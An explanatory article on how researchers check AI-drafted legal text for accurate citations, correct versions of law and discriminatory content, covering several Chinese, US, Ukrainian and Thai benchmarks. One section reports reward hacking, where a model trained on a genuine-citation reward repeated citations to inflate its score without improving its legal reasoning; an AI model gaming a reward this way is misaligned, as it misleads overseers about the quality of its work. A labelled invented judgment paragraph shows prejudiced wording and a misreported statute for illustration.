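# Checking AI-written legal text for legal accuracy and for discriminatory content

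## What legal accuracy and ethicality mean as evaluation criteria

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft legal documents, including a defendant's answer to a claim, a court's reasoning and its ruling. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers test such systems, reports that LLMs help courts sort incoming cases, draft documents and review decisions. A well-written draft can still be unusable. It may rely on a statute that does not exist, a mistake for which courts have sanctioned lawyers, or it may hold a party's birthplace against them. Researchers therefore score generated legal text separately for legal accuracy, which concerns the law the text relies on, and ethicality, which concerns prejudice and harm.

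Both criteria appear under those names in *CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. The researchers started with hundreds of thousands of documents from China Judgments Online, the public database of court decisions. They selected 50,000 that record both sides' arguments, used a computer to group similar ones, and drew 500 cases evenly from the groups. Published judgments usually name the evidence without reproducing it, so legal experts wrote the content of each item to match the facts the court had found. Each case has nearly eight items of evidence on average.

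From this material a model has to write four things:

- a statement of defence, given the plaintiff's claim and the evidence;
- the trial facts, given the claim, the defence and the evidence;
- the court's legal reasoning, given the claim, the defence and the facts;
- the judgment result, given the facts and the reasoning.

At every stage the model works from the real earlier documents rather than its own drafts, so a mistake in its defence cannot carry over into its ruling. An LLM judge (another language model prompted to grade the work) then scores each text from 1 to 10.

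For the defence statement and the reasoning, legal accuracy means that the text characterises the legal relationship precisely and refers correctly to the relevant laws, regulations and judicial interpretations. Characterising the relationship means deciding, for instance, whether money was a loan or a gift. For the judgment result, legal accuracy means that the cited provisions (numbered units of a law, such as articles) are accurate, complete and fit the case. Ethicality requires the reasoning to be lawful and reasonable and to contain nothing discriminatory, prejudicial or harmful.

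Li and colleagues score legal accuracy for the defence statement, the reasoning and the judgment result, but they score ethicality only for the reasoning. They score trial facts on neither criterion. Leaving legal accuracy out of the trial facts is reasonable, since a statement of facts need not cite any law. Limiting ethicality to the reasoning is harder to defend. A defence statement can rely on a stereotype about the plaintiff, a statement of facts can dwell on a witness's ethnicity for no reason, and a judgment result can treat one group more harshly without using offensive language. The marking instructions for defence statements do mention harmful content among the grounds for the lowest scores, but not as a separate criterion.

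### The parts of a judgment and the sources it cites

According to Li and colleagues, a Chinese court document generally has five parts. The procedure section records the claims, the defence and the lists of evidence. The trial facts section describes the events that the court has verified. In the reasoning section, the court analyses the disputed issues, selects legal rules and applies them to the facts. The judgment section contains the ruling and the legal provisions it is based on, and the tail contains the name of the court, the judges and other formalities. The court's own use of law is therefore mainly in the reasoning and judgment sections.

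Those parts can draw on sources of different rank. Laws rank below the constitution and are passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations, which may not contradict a law. Provincial and city congresses pass local regulations, which rank lower still. Ministries also issue rules. The Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations, which state how courts are to apply a law. These bind the lower courts but must stay within the law they interpret.

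The authority of precedent, a court's earlier decision in another case, varies by country. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's decision binds the courts below it, so anyone checking citations has to look up cases as well as statutes. In China, an ordinary judgment does not bind lower courts in later cases. The Supreme People's Court publishes selected "guiding cases", which judges may use in their reasoning but not as the legal basis of a ruling.

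The same court set out how to cite law correctly in 2009, in rules that Knut Benjamin Pißler translated into German as *Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zum Zitieren von normierenden Rechtsschriftstücken* (2009). A judgment must give the exact and complete name of the legal document and the number of the article and paragraph. If the wording is needed, the court must quote the whole article. When a judgment cites several sources together, laws and the legislature's interpretations of them come first, followed by administrative regulations, local regulations, the special regulations of autonomous areas and, last, judicial interpretations. Substantive law goes before procedural law. This is an order of presentation, so judicial interpretations are not optional just because they come last.

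What a court may cite also depends on the kind of case. Under the 2009 rules, a criminal judgment cites laws, legislative interpretations and judicial interpretations. A civil judgment may also cite administrative and local regulations where they apply. An administrative judgment, which settles a dispute between a citizen and a public authority, may cite ministry rules as well. In a civil case, a ministry rule can only support the reasoning, and only after the court has reviewed it and found it lawful and valid. Wang (汪) examines this restriction at length in *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*, an article on the duty of review. So a real rule, correctly named and numbered, can still be an improper basis for a civil ruling. If two sources conflict and the statute on legislation does not settle which one prevails, the court must refer the question to the competent authority. A generated judgment that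 instead declares one of them invalid exceeds the court's powers, even if it is well argued.

The rules do not require a citation to include a date or edition. "Article 12 of the such-and-such Law" is therefore complete in form, but a program that reads only the citation cannot be used to determine whether the law is in force, amended or repealed.

### Six questions inside two criteria

Legal accuracy and ethicality therefore each cover several things that can go wrong independently. The table breaks them into six questions and lists what a human or automatic checker needs in order to answer each.

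| Criterion | Question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal accuracy | Does the cited provision exist? | A reference database: a collection of laws or decisions in which to look it up |
| Legal accuracy | Is this the version that governs the case? | Dated versions of the law, and the dates of the events |
| Legal accuracy | Does the provision's text support the statement? | The full text of the provision |
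| Legal accuracy | Does the provision apply to the facts? | The facts, the legal question and a judgment about both |
| Ethicality | Is the wording acceptable? | The document, and a standard for what counts as discriminatory, prejudicial or harmful |
| Ethicality | Does a party's identity change the result? | Further drafts from the same model, with only the identity altered |

The accuracy questions become harder down the table. A database lookup can settle whether a cited article exists, but competent lawyers can disagree about whether it applies. Judging applicability includes characterising the legal relationship, because whether the money was a loan or a gift determines which articles are relevant. It also includes identifying omissions. A checker that goes through the citations one by one will miss any article that the document should have cited but didn't, although the definition for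 judgment results requires completeness.

Take an invented paragraph from a generated judgment:

> The tenant, a migrant worker from Henan, stopped paying rent in March 2022. Workers of this sort seldom honour their debts. Article 577 of the Civil Code provides that a tenant in arrears owes the landlord double the unpaid rent. The tenant shall therefore pay 24,000 yuan.

The paragraph passes on existence because the Civil Code does contain an Article 577. It passes on version because the Code has been in force since January 2021 and the arrears began in 2022. It passes on applicability because the article governs breach of contract, and failing to pay rent is a breach. It fails on support because the article requires the party in breach to perform, take remedial measures or compensate for losses, and contains nothing about doubling the rent.

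The second sentence fails the wording test. This paragraph alone cannot show whether the tenant's identity also changed the result. Finding out would require running the model again, preferably many times, with a tenant from Shanghai and every other fact the same, to see whether the sum falls to 12,000 yuan. Deleting the offensive sentence would make the wording acceptable, but the model might still double the amount that people from Henan must pay. A draft can also insult the tenant but award the correct amount. The attribute changed in the rerun must be one that the law treats as irrelevant, unlike a defendant's age, which can properly decide whether there is criminal responsibility at all.

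Recent models make such errors. In *Pub-LawBench*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the four drafting tasks from CaseGen to newer systems. Google's Gemini 3, writing a court's reasoning about a developer who had blocked access with construction waste, relied on the Property Law, which China has repealed. The paper counts this as a hallucination (fabricated or false output). Strictly, it is a question of version, and the answer depends on when the waste was dumped, since a court may have to apply an old law to old events. In another example, the model had to find the Civil Code articles that excuse a rescuer from paying for damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the rescue as an act of necessity, while the reference answer (the human-written solution used for comparison) treats it as benevolent intervention in another person's affairs, under a different article. Checking citations against a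 database that lists repealed laws without marking them as repealed would not catch the use of the Property Law. No lookup can settle the choice between necessity and benevolent intervention, because it is a question of applicability.

Zheng and colleagues calculate their citation score by multiplying validity by applicability. They check validity by strict matching against a database and have another model, GPT-4o, judge applicability. A zero on either factor makes the score zero. This sensibly prevents a real but irrelevant article from earning credit, but the score has no separate term for a provision that is real, relevant and misreported, which is the fault in the invented paragraph.

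### How other benchmarks divide the field

There is no agreed division of the subject. A wider map than CaseGen's came earlier from an overlapping team at Tsinghua University. Li, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *LexEval*, arranged 14,150 questions on Chinese law into 23 tasks at six levels of ability: memorisation, understanding, logic inference, discrimination, generation and ethics. ("Discrimination" here is the ability to tell things apart, such as relevant and irrelevant cases. Prejudice comes under ethics.)

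LexEval has separate tasks for several of the six questions. In Legal Rule, the model gets an article number and must give the matching content. Legal Evolution, with 300 questions, tests knowledge of how the law has changed, such as the lowering of the age of criminal responsibility to 12. In Article Prediction, the model reads a description of a criminal case and must identify the article that covers it. The ethics level has 1,000 questions on bias and discrimination, 1,000 on morality and 500 on privacy.

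Only the generation level requires a model to write, while everything else, including ethics, is multiple choice. A model can therefore score well on ethics by recognising prejudice in a question and still write prejudiced text in a draft. Hu and colleagues make a similar complaint about the privacy questions, which mostly test knowledge of privacy law rather than whether a model protects anyone's privacy. They also object to scoring generated text with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. A wrong article number barely lowers the score, even though it may make the document unusable.

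Answer keys need checking too. In the English version of one Article Prediction example, a defendant sold 0.7 grams of methamphetamine, and the printed key gives Article 490 of the Criminal Law as the correct answer. The Criminal Law's numbering stops at 452, and the article on drug trafficking is 347, which was among the options. The error was presumably made in preparing the example, and a check that the cited article exists would catch it.

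Surveys published in 2026 group the evaluation criteria differently. Hu and colleagues separate the accuracy of the output, the quality of the legal reasoning and trustworthiness. They place citing authentic and correct provisions under reasoning, and discrimination by gender or geographic origin under trustworthiness. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey of systems that carry out legal tasks in several steps, uses the categories of substantive correctness, correctness of reasoning, and ethics. Its ethics category is much broader than CaseGen's ethicality because it covers misleading guidance and practising law without a licence as well as biased behaviour. Two scores labelled "ethics" may therefore measure very different things.

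Ethicality is also the criterion that benchmark designers most readily leave out. Zheng and colleagues reused the CaseGen tasks without it. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for appeal judgments, scores the verdict, the facts, the legal application and the logic, but not ethics. *LexGenius* (2025) includes ethical judgment and social impact, but tests them through 8,385 multiple-choice questions. At least one large test, JudiFair, is devoted to the influence of a party's identity. Hu and colleagues discuss it as their example of trustworthiness, and they find that toxic content in legal settings is largely unexamined. Of these benchmarks, only CaseGen scores prejudice in the text a model writes.

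### Measuring a checker

An automatic checker for any of the six questions can miss a faulty document or flag a sound one. Four measures describe how often it makes these mistakes. A flag on a faulty document is a true positive (TP), and a flag on a sound one is a false positive (FP). An unflagged faulty document is a false negative (FN), and an unflagged sound one is a true negative (TN).

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
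- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of faulty documents that the checker catches.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only if both are high.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of sound documents that the checker flags by mistake.

Some studies count a correct citation, rather than a faulty one, as the "positive". Their precision and recall measure how well the checker recognises correct citations, so they cannot be compared with figures for catching faulty ones.

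Precision depends heavily on how rare the fault is. Suppose a court receives 1,000 documents, of which 5 contain a fault, and runs a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. On average this happens:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Sound | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |

The checker raises about 54 flags, and 4 or 5 of them are right. Precision is 8% and F1 is 0.15. Overall accuracy, the share of documents it classifies correctly, is 95%, but a program that never flags anything would reach 99.5%.

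If half of the 1,000 documents in a test set are faulty, the same checker raises 475 flags, of which 450 are right, so its precision is 95%. Researchers often build test sets with many faults because a reliable measurement would take far too long with only five faults per 1,000 documents. A published precision or F1 figure may therefore be a poor guide to how the tool would perform in a registry where faults are rare. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided the faults and the documents are of a similar kind. For the court in the example, reducing false alarms would help far more than raising recall to 100%, which would catch only half a faulty document more on average. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and the same recall, nearly half of the flags would be right.

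## Checking that a cited provision exists

A typical program checks that a cited provision exists by finding the citation in the text, converting it to a standard form, looking it up in a reference database and comparing the wording with the official version. A mistake at any step can make the program flag a correct citation or miss a fabricated one.

### From a sentence to a database record

Programs usually extract citations with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "the word Article, then a number, then the name of a law". A pattern finds only the citation forms its programmer thought of. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, a study of Ukrainian law, Ovcharov (2026) extracted citations of articles in sixteen legal codes and the constitution, but not citations of other laws by name, so a model could have invented an entire statute without lowering its score.

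A language model handles unusual phrasing better, but it can change the text it copies. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used one to extract case names and quotations from US court briefs. They accepted only strings that appear word for word in the brief, so the extraction could not introduce copying errors.

The next step is normalisation, which converts the different ways of writing a citation into one key. "Article 577 of the Civil Code", "Civil Code, art. 577" and the same number in Chinese numerals must all become (Civil Code, 577). "Articles 461–466" must become six keys, and "the said Law" must be replaced with the law named a sentence earlier. Articles that a legislature inserted later are easy to misread. In China's Criminal Law, for example, Article 133 covers causing a serious traffic accident and Article 133-1 covers dangerous driving. If the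 pattern matches only the "133" in "133-1", the checker will look up Article 133 and wrongly report that it has verified the citation.

Citations of US cases have more parts. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. Page 767 is the pinpoint, the page that supports the statement, and the brackets give the court and the year. A lookup needs the volume, the reporter and the first page. Lawyers often leave the first page out of later references and give only the pinpoint page, as in "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". In one of Liu and colleagues' test runs, a program looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the decision starts on page 599.

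The program must then check that the case name matches. One citation that Liu and colleagues collected was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lookup of the numbers alone would have accepted the citation.

### Comparing the wording

The articles of China's Civil Code are numbered from 1 to 1,260 without a gap, so any number a model picks in that range belongs to a real article. To catch a wrong citation, a checking program has to compare the article's text with the claim it is cited to support.

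Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, turned that comparison into a score, the Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate:

Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate = citations with the correct name, number and content / all citations extracted

In November 2026 an overlapping team, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, built a successor with this matching rule:

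1. Extract the name of the law, the article number and the content that the text attributes to it.
2. Use SimBERT, a language model that represents texts as lists of numbers, to measure how close this content is in meaning to every provision in the database.
3. Take the closest real provision as the match.
4. Accept the citation only if the number is the same, the name is on a list of accepted names for that law, and the content occurs in the official text.

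Searching by meaning, even when the text supplies a number, assumes that models usually get the gist of a provision right when the label is wrong. Hu, Gan and colleagues found some evidence for this. They took three models' answers to 100 difficult questions, replaced the statutes in them with the closest real ones, and asked three lawyers whether the replacements were right. The lawyers judged 74% to 84% of them correct, depending on the model.

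Suppose a draft judgment about unpaid rent quotes two articles of the Civil Code:

| Citation in the draft | Content in the draft | Closest real provision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 577 | A party that fails to perform a contract must perform it, take remedial measures or compensate for losses | Article 577 | Number, name and text agree: accepted |
| Article 712 | If a tenant fails to pay rent without good reason, the landlord may demand payment within a reasonable period | Article 722 | Name and text agree, number does not: rejected |

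The score is 1/2, or 0.5. A lookup by number would have given 2/2, since the Code does have an Article 712, which deals with the landlord's duty to make repairs.

The two papers apply the text test in opposite directions. As written, the 2025 formula requires the complete official text to appear inside the quotation. A draft that accurately quotes one sentence of a long article would therefore fail, while a draft that quotes the whole article and adds an invented sentence would pass. The 2026 rule requires the quotation to appear inside the official text, so the first draft would pass and the second would fail. However, a quotation that stops just before an exception would still pass.

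Both versions require close wording, so they reject accurate paraphrases. Duplicate provisions can also cause errors. Article 577 repeats, word for word, an article of the Contract Law, which the Civil Code replaced. If the database holds both, the closest match may be the old article, and the program will reject a correct citation because the law's name and the article number differ.

A larger gap is that the 2025 instructions tell the extracting model to ignore any citation that gives only the law's name and article number. Many of the citations in a judgment take that form, because the Chinese citation rules require an article's full text only where the wording is needed. A court that used this score alone would leave those citations unchecked, so it also needs an ordinary lookup.

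Hu, Gan and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 1,988 questions about Chinese civil and criminal law. GPT-4o scored 16.0%, Llama 3.1 405B 5.0% and GPT-4o mini 0.8%. An answer fails if even one word of the recited article is wrong, so GPT-4o did not necessarily invent the laws in the 84% of answers that failed. The scores mostly measure how well a model can recite Chinese statutes from memory.

The automatic verdict matched the majority verdict of three lawyers on 98 of 100 sampled answers. However, the low scores suggest that most of these answers were faulty, which would make high agreement easy to reach.

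### Using the check to train a model

Because the check needs no human marker, developers can also use it to train models. Hu, Gan and colleagues built it into preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. The better answer came from a prepared set with verified statutes, and the worse one from the model itself. Before each round they dropped the questions that the model already answered with genuine statutes and in terms close to the prepared answer, so later rounds concentrated on the hard questions.

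GLM4-Chat-9B, a small Chinese model, started at 6.5%. It reached 26.9% after ordinary training on the prepared answers and 38.4% after three rounds of preference training. Without the step that selects hard questions, it reached only 28.5%. Training helped, but most of the statutes the trained model recited still failed the test.

Ovcharov also tried preference training. For each of 2,244 Ukrainian court decisions from 2024, a program produced one text with a genuine citation and a copy with a corrupted one. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to pick the genuine version in 99.7% of the validation pairs, which looks far better than the earlier figure.

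The task was too easy. Both texts came from the same template, so only the citation differed. In about a quarter of the pairs, the corrupted article number lay between 9000 and 9999. No Ukrainian code has that many articles, so a model can reject those numbers by counting digits. In about half, the program had attached the number to an unrelated code, which clashed with the surrounding text. Accuracy passed 95% before the model had seen a quarter of the training data. Ovcharov concludes that the result does not show the model learned which statute governs a dispute, and withdraws an earlier claim that the method could replace human oversight. A fairer test would swap the correct article for a neighbouring one from the same chapter.

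Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hu, Xiao and colleagues used the share of an answer's citations that are genuine as one reward. An answer with no citations gets zero, because otherwise a model could get the top score by citing nothing.

They then tested whether a model would exploit this reward. All three versions in the table started from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The "right provisions" score measures how well the answers apply the law the case requires.

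| Training | Share of genuine citations | Right provisions | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Reward active throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Reward switched off once progress stalls | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

With the reward active throughout, the share of genuine citations rose to 93%, but the model was hardly any better at applying the right law. It had learned to repeat citations, and the average number of mentions of each correct and relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87. An answer with two genuine and two invented citations scores 0.5, but citing each genuine one nine times raises the score to 18/20, or 0.9. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

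Repetition may not be the full explanation. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that the number of invented citations also fell, from roughly 1.5 per answer to 0.8. But a reader now has to read four times as many citations, and the argument is no better.

As a remedy, Hu, Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the reward when the model's results on a separate set of cases stop improving, and returning the model to its best earlier state. This kept the citations to about four per answer. A simpler precaution would be to count each provision only once per answer. Even then, a model could pad its answers with real but irrelevant provisions, so the reward should also depend on whether each provision applies.

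### What a missing record means

All these methods assume that the database is complete. Ovcharov, who works for the legal AI company LEX AI, measured what happens when it is not. The study's database is a citation graph, a record of which court decisions cite which provisions. A program extracted this record from Ukraine's national registry of decisions. A provision counts as real if at least one decision in the graph cites it, and an answer's score is the share of its citations that appear in the graph.

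Four commercial models each answered the same 100 legal questions. Ovcharov scored the 400 responses twice, changing only the citation graph. The sparse version, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records. The dense version, which the company derived from the same registry ten weeks later, had 331 million.

| Model | Citations | Sparse: average score | Sparse: citations missing | Dense: average score | Dense: citations missing |
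|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 483 | 0.855 | 129 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 424 | 0.823 | 90 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 386 | 0.822 | 87 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 361 | 0.791 | 80 | 0.989 | 1 |

These models appear to invent 15% to 21% of their citations when their text is checked against the sparse graph, but only 0.1% to 1.1% when the same text is checked against the dense graph.

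The sparse-graph scores showed plausible but misleading differences between areas of law. Scores were low in family and labour law (0.46 and 0.49 for Nova Pro) because the graph held few citations of those codes, and perfect in constitutional law because the program accepted every constitutional citation without looking it up. In the dense graph, every model scores at least 0.96 in every subject.

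The reason is that a small sample of decisions misses rarely cited provisions first. If the graph keeps each citation record with probability *p*, a provision with *k* citations appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The sparse graph had about 0.15% of the records. At that rate, a provision with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of appearing, and one with 100 citations has a 14% chance. The score therefore measures how often courts cite a provision. To test this explanation, Ovcharov randomly reduced the dense graph to the size of the sparse one, and its scores differed from the real sparse scores by 0.018 on average. Real collection is not random, since a program may work through one court or one year at a time, but random sampling was evidently a good enough approximation here.

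The sparse graph had flagged 54 different citations by LEX Chat, the company's own chatbot, but an independent register of legislation confirmed that all 54 articles exist. (Ovcharov scored LEX Chat's answers separately from the 400 because the chatbot searches the same court registry that the graph comes from, which gives it an unfair advantage.) Six of the 54 were the consecutive articles of the Customs Code that deal with customs offences. In the first version of the paper, Ovcharov took these false alarms as a sign that the check was cautious, but in the revised version he accepts that they carried no information about fabrication.

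The dense graph lacked only four of the citations in the 400 responses, and between them they show what a missing record can mean:

- Article 393 of the Housing Code is a fabrication, because the Code ends at 193.
- Article 1522 of the Civil Code is a fabrication too, because that Code ends at 1308.
- Article 210 of the Labour Code is real and in force. No decision in the graph cites it, so this is a gap in the database.
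- Article 261 of the Labour Code is unresolved. The Code runs to 265, but the register has no text for 261 in any edition, nor for its neighbours 262 and 264. That pattern suggests repeal, although the register may just be incomplete.

A lookup returns "not found" in all four cases. If a program reports this as "fabricated", it will sometimes wrongly imply that a lawyer invented a law that is real. Listing the highest article number of each code would have settled the first two cases, and keeping repealed articles in the database with a label would probably have settled the last.

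The dense graph cannot rank the models. Each model had exactly one citation missing. Nova Lite's score of 0.989 is the average of 90 perfect answers and one zero, so its missing citation was apparently the only one in that answer. Nova Pro's was one of several, which lowered its score less. The ranking therefore depends on how many citations happened to be in the affected answer. To see how far chance could explain the differences, Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions at random 5,000 times, and no pair of models differed reliably on either graph. A much larger set of questions might separate them.

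The sparse ranking was no more reliable. Claude Haiku came first when Ovcharov averaged over answers, but pooling all the citations would have put it last, because 27% of its citations were missing, the largest share of any model.

The dense results may also understate fabrication. The graph contains errors from the automatic extraction, including articles of the constitution that do not exist, so some fabricated citations may pass the check. A register of legislation is a better reference than a collection of provisions that courts have cited. With either, a fabrication rate means little unless the study also gives the size and date of the database.

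Case law has the same problem, and the free collections are less complete. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for citation checkers that includes 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener, a free US database, returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 flagged 11%. The better checkers looked for the case elsewhere before deciding. Commercial databases such as Westlaw fill many of the gaps, but people who represent themselves in court often can't access them.

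### How often models invent citations

The best-known early error rates come from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested four models with direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as whether a case existed or what the court had decided. ChatGPT 4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. These figures don't measure how often models invent citations. A model that drafts a brief chooses which cases to cite, and it can choose famous ones, about which the tested models made fewer mistakes.

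Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use. They collected court filings that contained fabricated citations, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default model for free users. They checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the answers against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reporter reference belonged to different cases.

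GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%, an increase too large to be explained by chance. The answers averaged about eleven citations each. If errors are independent, a document with eleven citations has a 13% chance of containing at least one fabricated case at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's.

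It is not clear why the rate went up again. Newer models cite more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 did, and these are harder to get right. But GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate, so obscurity cannot be the whole explanation. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there is more to check even when the rate stays the same.

Models seem to invent cases more readily than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 189 answers to essay questions, and a law graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. The graduate found errors in 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) and 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). These figures include real sources that the model misquoted, so the share of invented ones is lower. Only one person did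 the checking, and all three models were at least a year old when the study came out.

The same study shows why an error rate can mislead on its own. Without examples or extra material in the prompt, o3 got 34.7% of its citations wrong and GPT-4o got 11.7% wrong. But o3 made 681 citations and GPT-4o made 103, so o3 produced almost five times as many correct ones. The law professors also gave o3 higher marks, 29.8 out of 100 against 16.2 for GPT-4o. Supplying the text of the relevant statutes lowered the error rate for all three models. Claude 3 Opus's rate fell from 14.6% to 5.1%.

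Accuracy also depends on where the user lives. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for an applicable law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. They found serious errors in 24%, 37% and 46% of responses, respectively.

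Checking only the name of the law would have caught almost none of these errors. Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that did not exist. In the other faulty responses, the law was real, but the cited section did not exist or did not match the model's summary. Errors were most common in responses that cited local law. All the responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act. Curran and colleagues suspect that the training data contained less text about smaller jurisdictions, but they could not inspect it.

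Newer results are much better, at least for statutes. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law. It counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section, but not if the law was real and only missing from the database. Working from memory, the best models almost never invented a section. The 33 models together produced 19,815 invented citations, of which 16,209 named a law that does not exist. Two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, produced most of those. A program that extracts only articles of known codes, as Ovcharov's did, would miss nearly all the citations to nonexistent laws.

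In *NitiBench+*, the 13 proprietary models and two DeepSeek models cited almost no nonexistent sections when they had a search tool. Of the sections Qwen3-8B cited, 19.2% still did not exist. The figure was 19.4% for OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model built for legal work. Both rarely or never used the tool.

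## Checking which version of the law governs the case

A draft can cite a real provision and quote it perfectly but still rely on the wrong law if the provision took effect after the events in the case or ended before them. To check temporal validity, a program has to compare the dates when the provision was in force with the dates of the relevant events.

### When a law governs

A law enters into force on the date it sets, often months after its adoption. An amendment changes part of a law, and a repeal, which can be implicit, ends it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, built a test from seven kinds of link that the European Union's legal database records between acts. These links include "repeals", "implicitly repeals", "extends validity" and "rendered obsolete by", and a checker has to turn each into dates.

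Courts keep applying laws for years after their repeal. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the law that normally governs an event is the one in force when it happened, since people could only follow the rules that existed at the time.

When China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law, the Property Law, the Security Law and several other statutes on January 1, 2021, the Supreme People's Court issued rules for the transition. They keep non-retroactivity as the default and add exceptions. The main ones are:

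- The Code applies to earlier events where, among other conditions, it better protects people's lawful rights.
- Where the old law had no rule on a point and the Code has one, the court may apply the Code, unless this would clearly harm a party's rights or reasonable expectations.
- Where the old law had only a general principle, it still governs, but the court may use the Code's more specific rule in its reasoning.
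- Where a contract predates the Code but the dispute is about performance after the Code took effect, the Code's rules on performance apply.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a guarantee given in 2016 that reaches court in 2023. Suppose the guarantor was a shopkeeper who promised to repay a friend's loan if the friend did not, and the document does not specify whether the lender must pursue the friend first. The loan fell due in March 2020, the lender demanded payment from the shopkeeper that summer, and the case came to court in early 2023.

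Under Article 19 of the Security Law, a guarantor whose contract doesn't specify the type of liability is jointly liable, so the lender can demand the money from the shopkeeper at once. Article 686 of the Civil Code reverses this presumption, so the lender must first sue the friend and try to enforce the judgment. A draft that applies the newer Civil Code would therefore let the shopkeeper refuse to pay until the lender has done this, although the lender accepted the guarantee under a law that allowed an immediate claim. The exception for more protective rules doesn't obviously justify applying the Civil Code, because protecting the shopkeeper takes a right away from the lender.

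Choosing the older text automatically would also cause mistakes. The Succession Law did not let nieces and nephews inherit in place of a dead parent, but the Code does. Under the transitional rules, they can inherit even from someone who died before 2021, if nobody else inherits and the estate had not already been settled. A program that looked up the law in force on the date of death would wrongly exclude them.

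### TALD-Bench

Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench (Temporal Applicable-Law Determination) to test whether models choose the right version of the law. It draws on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, half applying the old statutes and half the Civil Code. A model gets the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and has to list the provisions that apply. A concordance links the Code's articles to any predecessors in the old statutes, so a program can detect when a model has cited the right rule from the wrong statute.

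The score for a case is:

TALD score = provisions named in the right version / all provisions named by the model, the court or both

Suppose the court applied three provisions of the old law. A model that names the three corresponding provisions of the Code instead scores 0, even though it identified every legal issue. A model that names two of the old provisions, misses the third and adds an irrelevant one scores 2/4, or 0.5. The score therefore depends on choosing both the right version and the right provisions, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the model chose the right version in 70% of cases.

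Huang and colleagues ran nine models on four random samples, each with 100 cases of either kind. The last column shows the results when they added a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively.

| Model, with reasoning on | Code governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
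| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

Every model scores above 0.70 on cases governed by the Code and below 0.25 on cases governed by the old law. This gap could easily go unnoticed with an ordinary test set. If only one case in ten fell under the old law, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average 0.77 despite failing nearly every old-law case.

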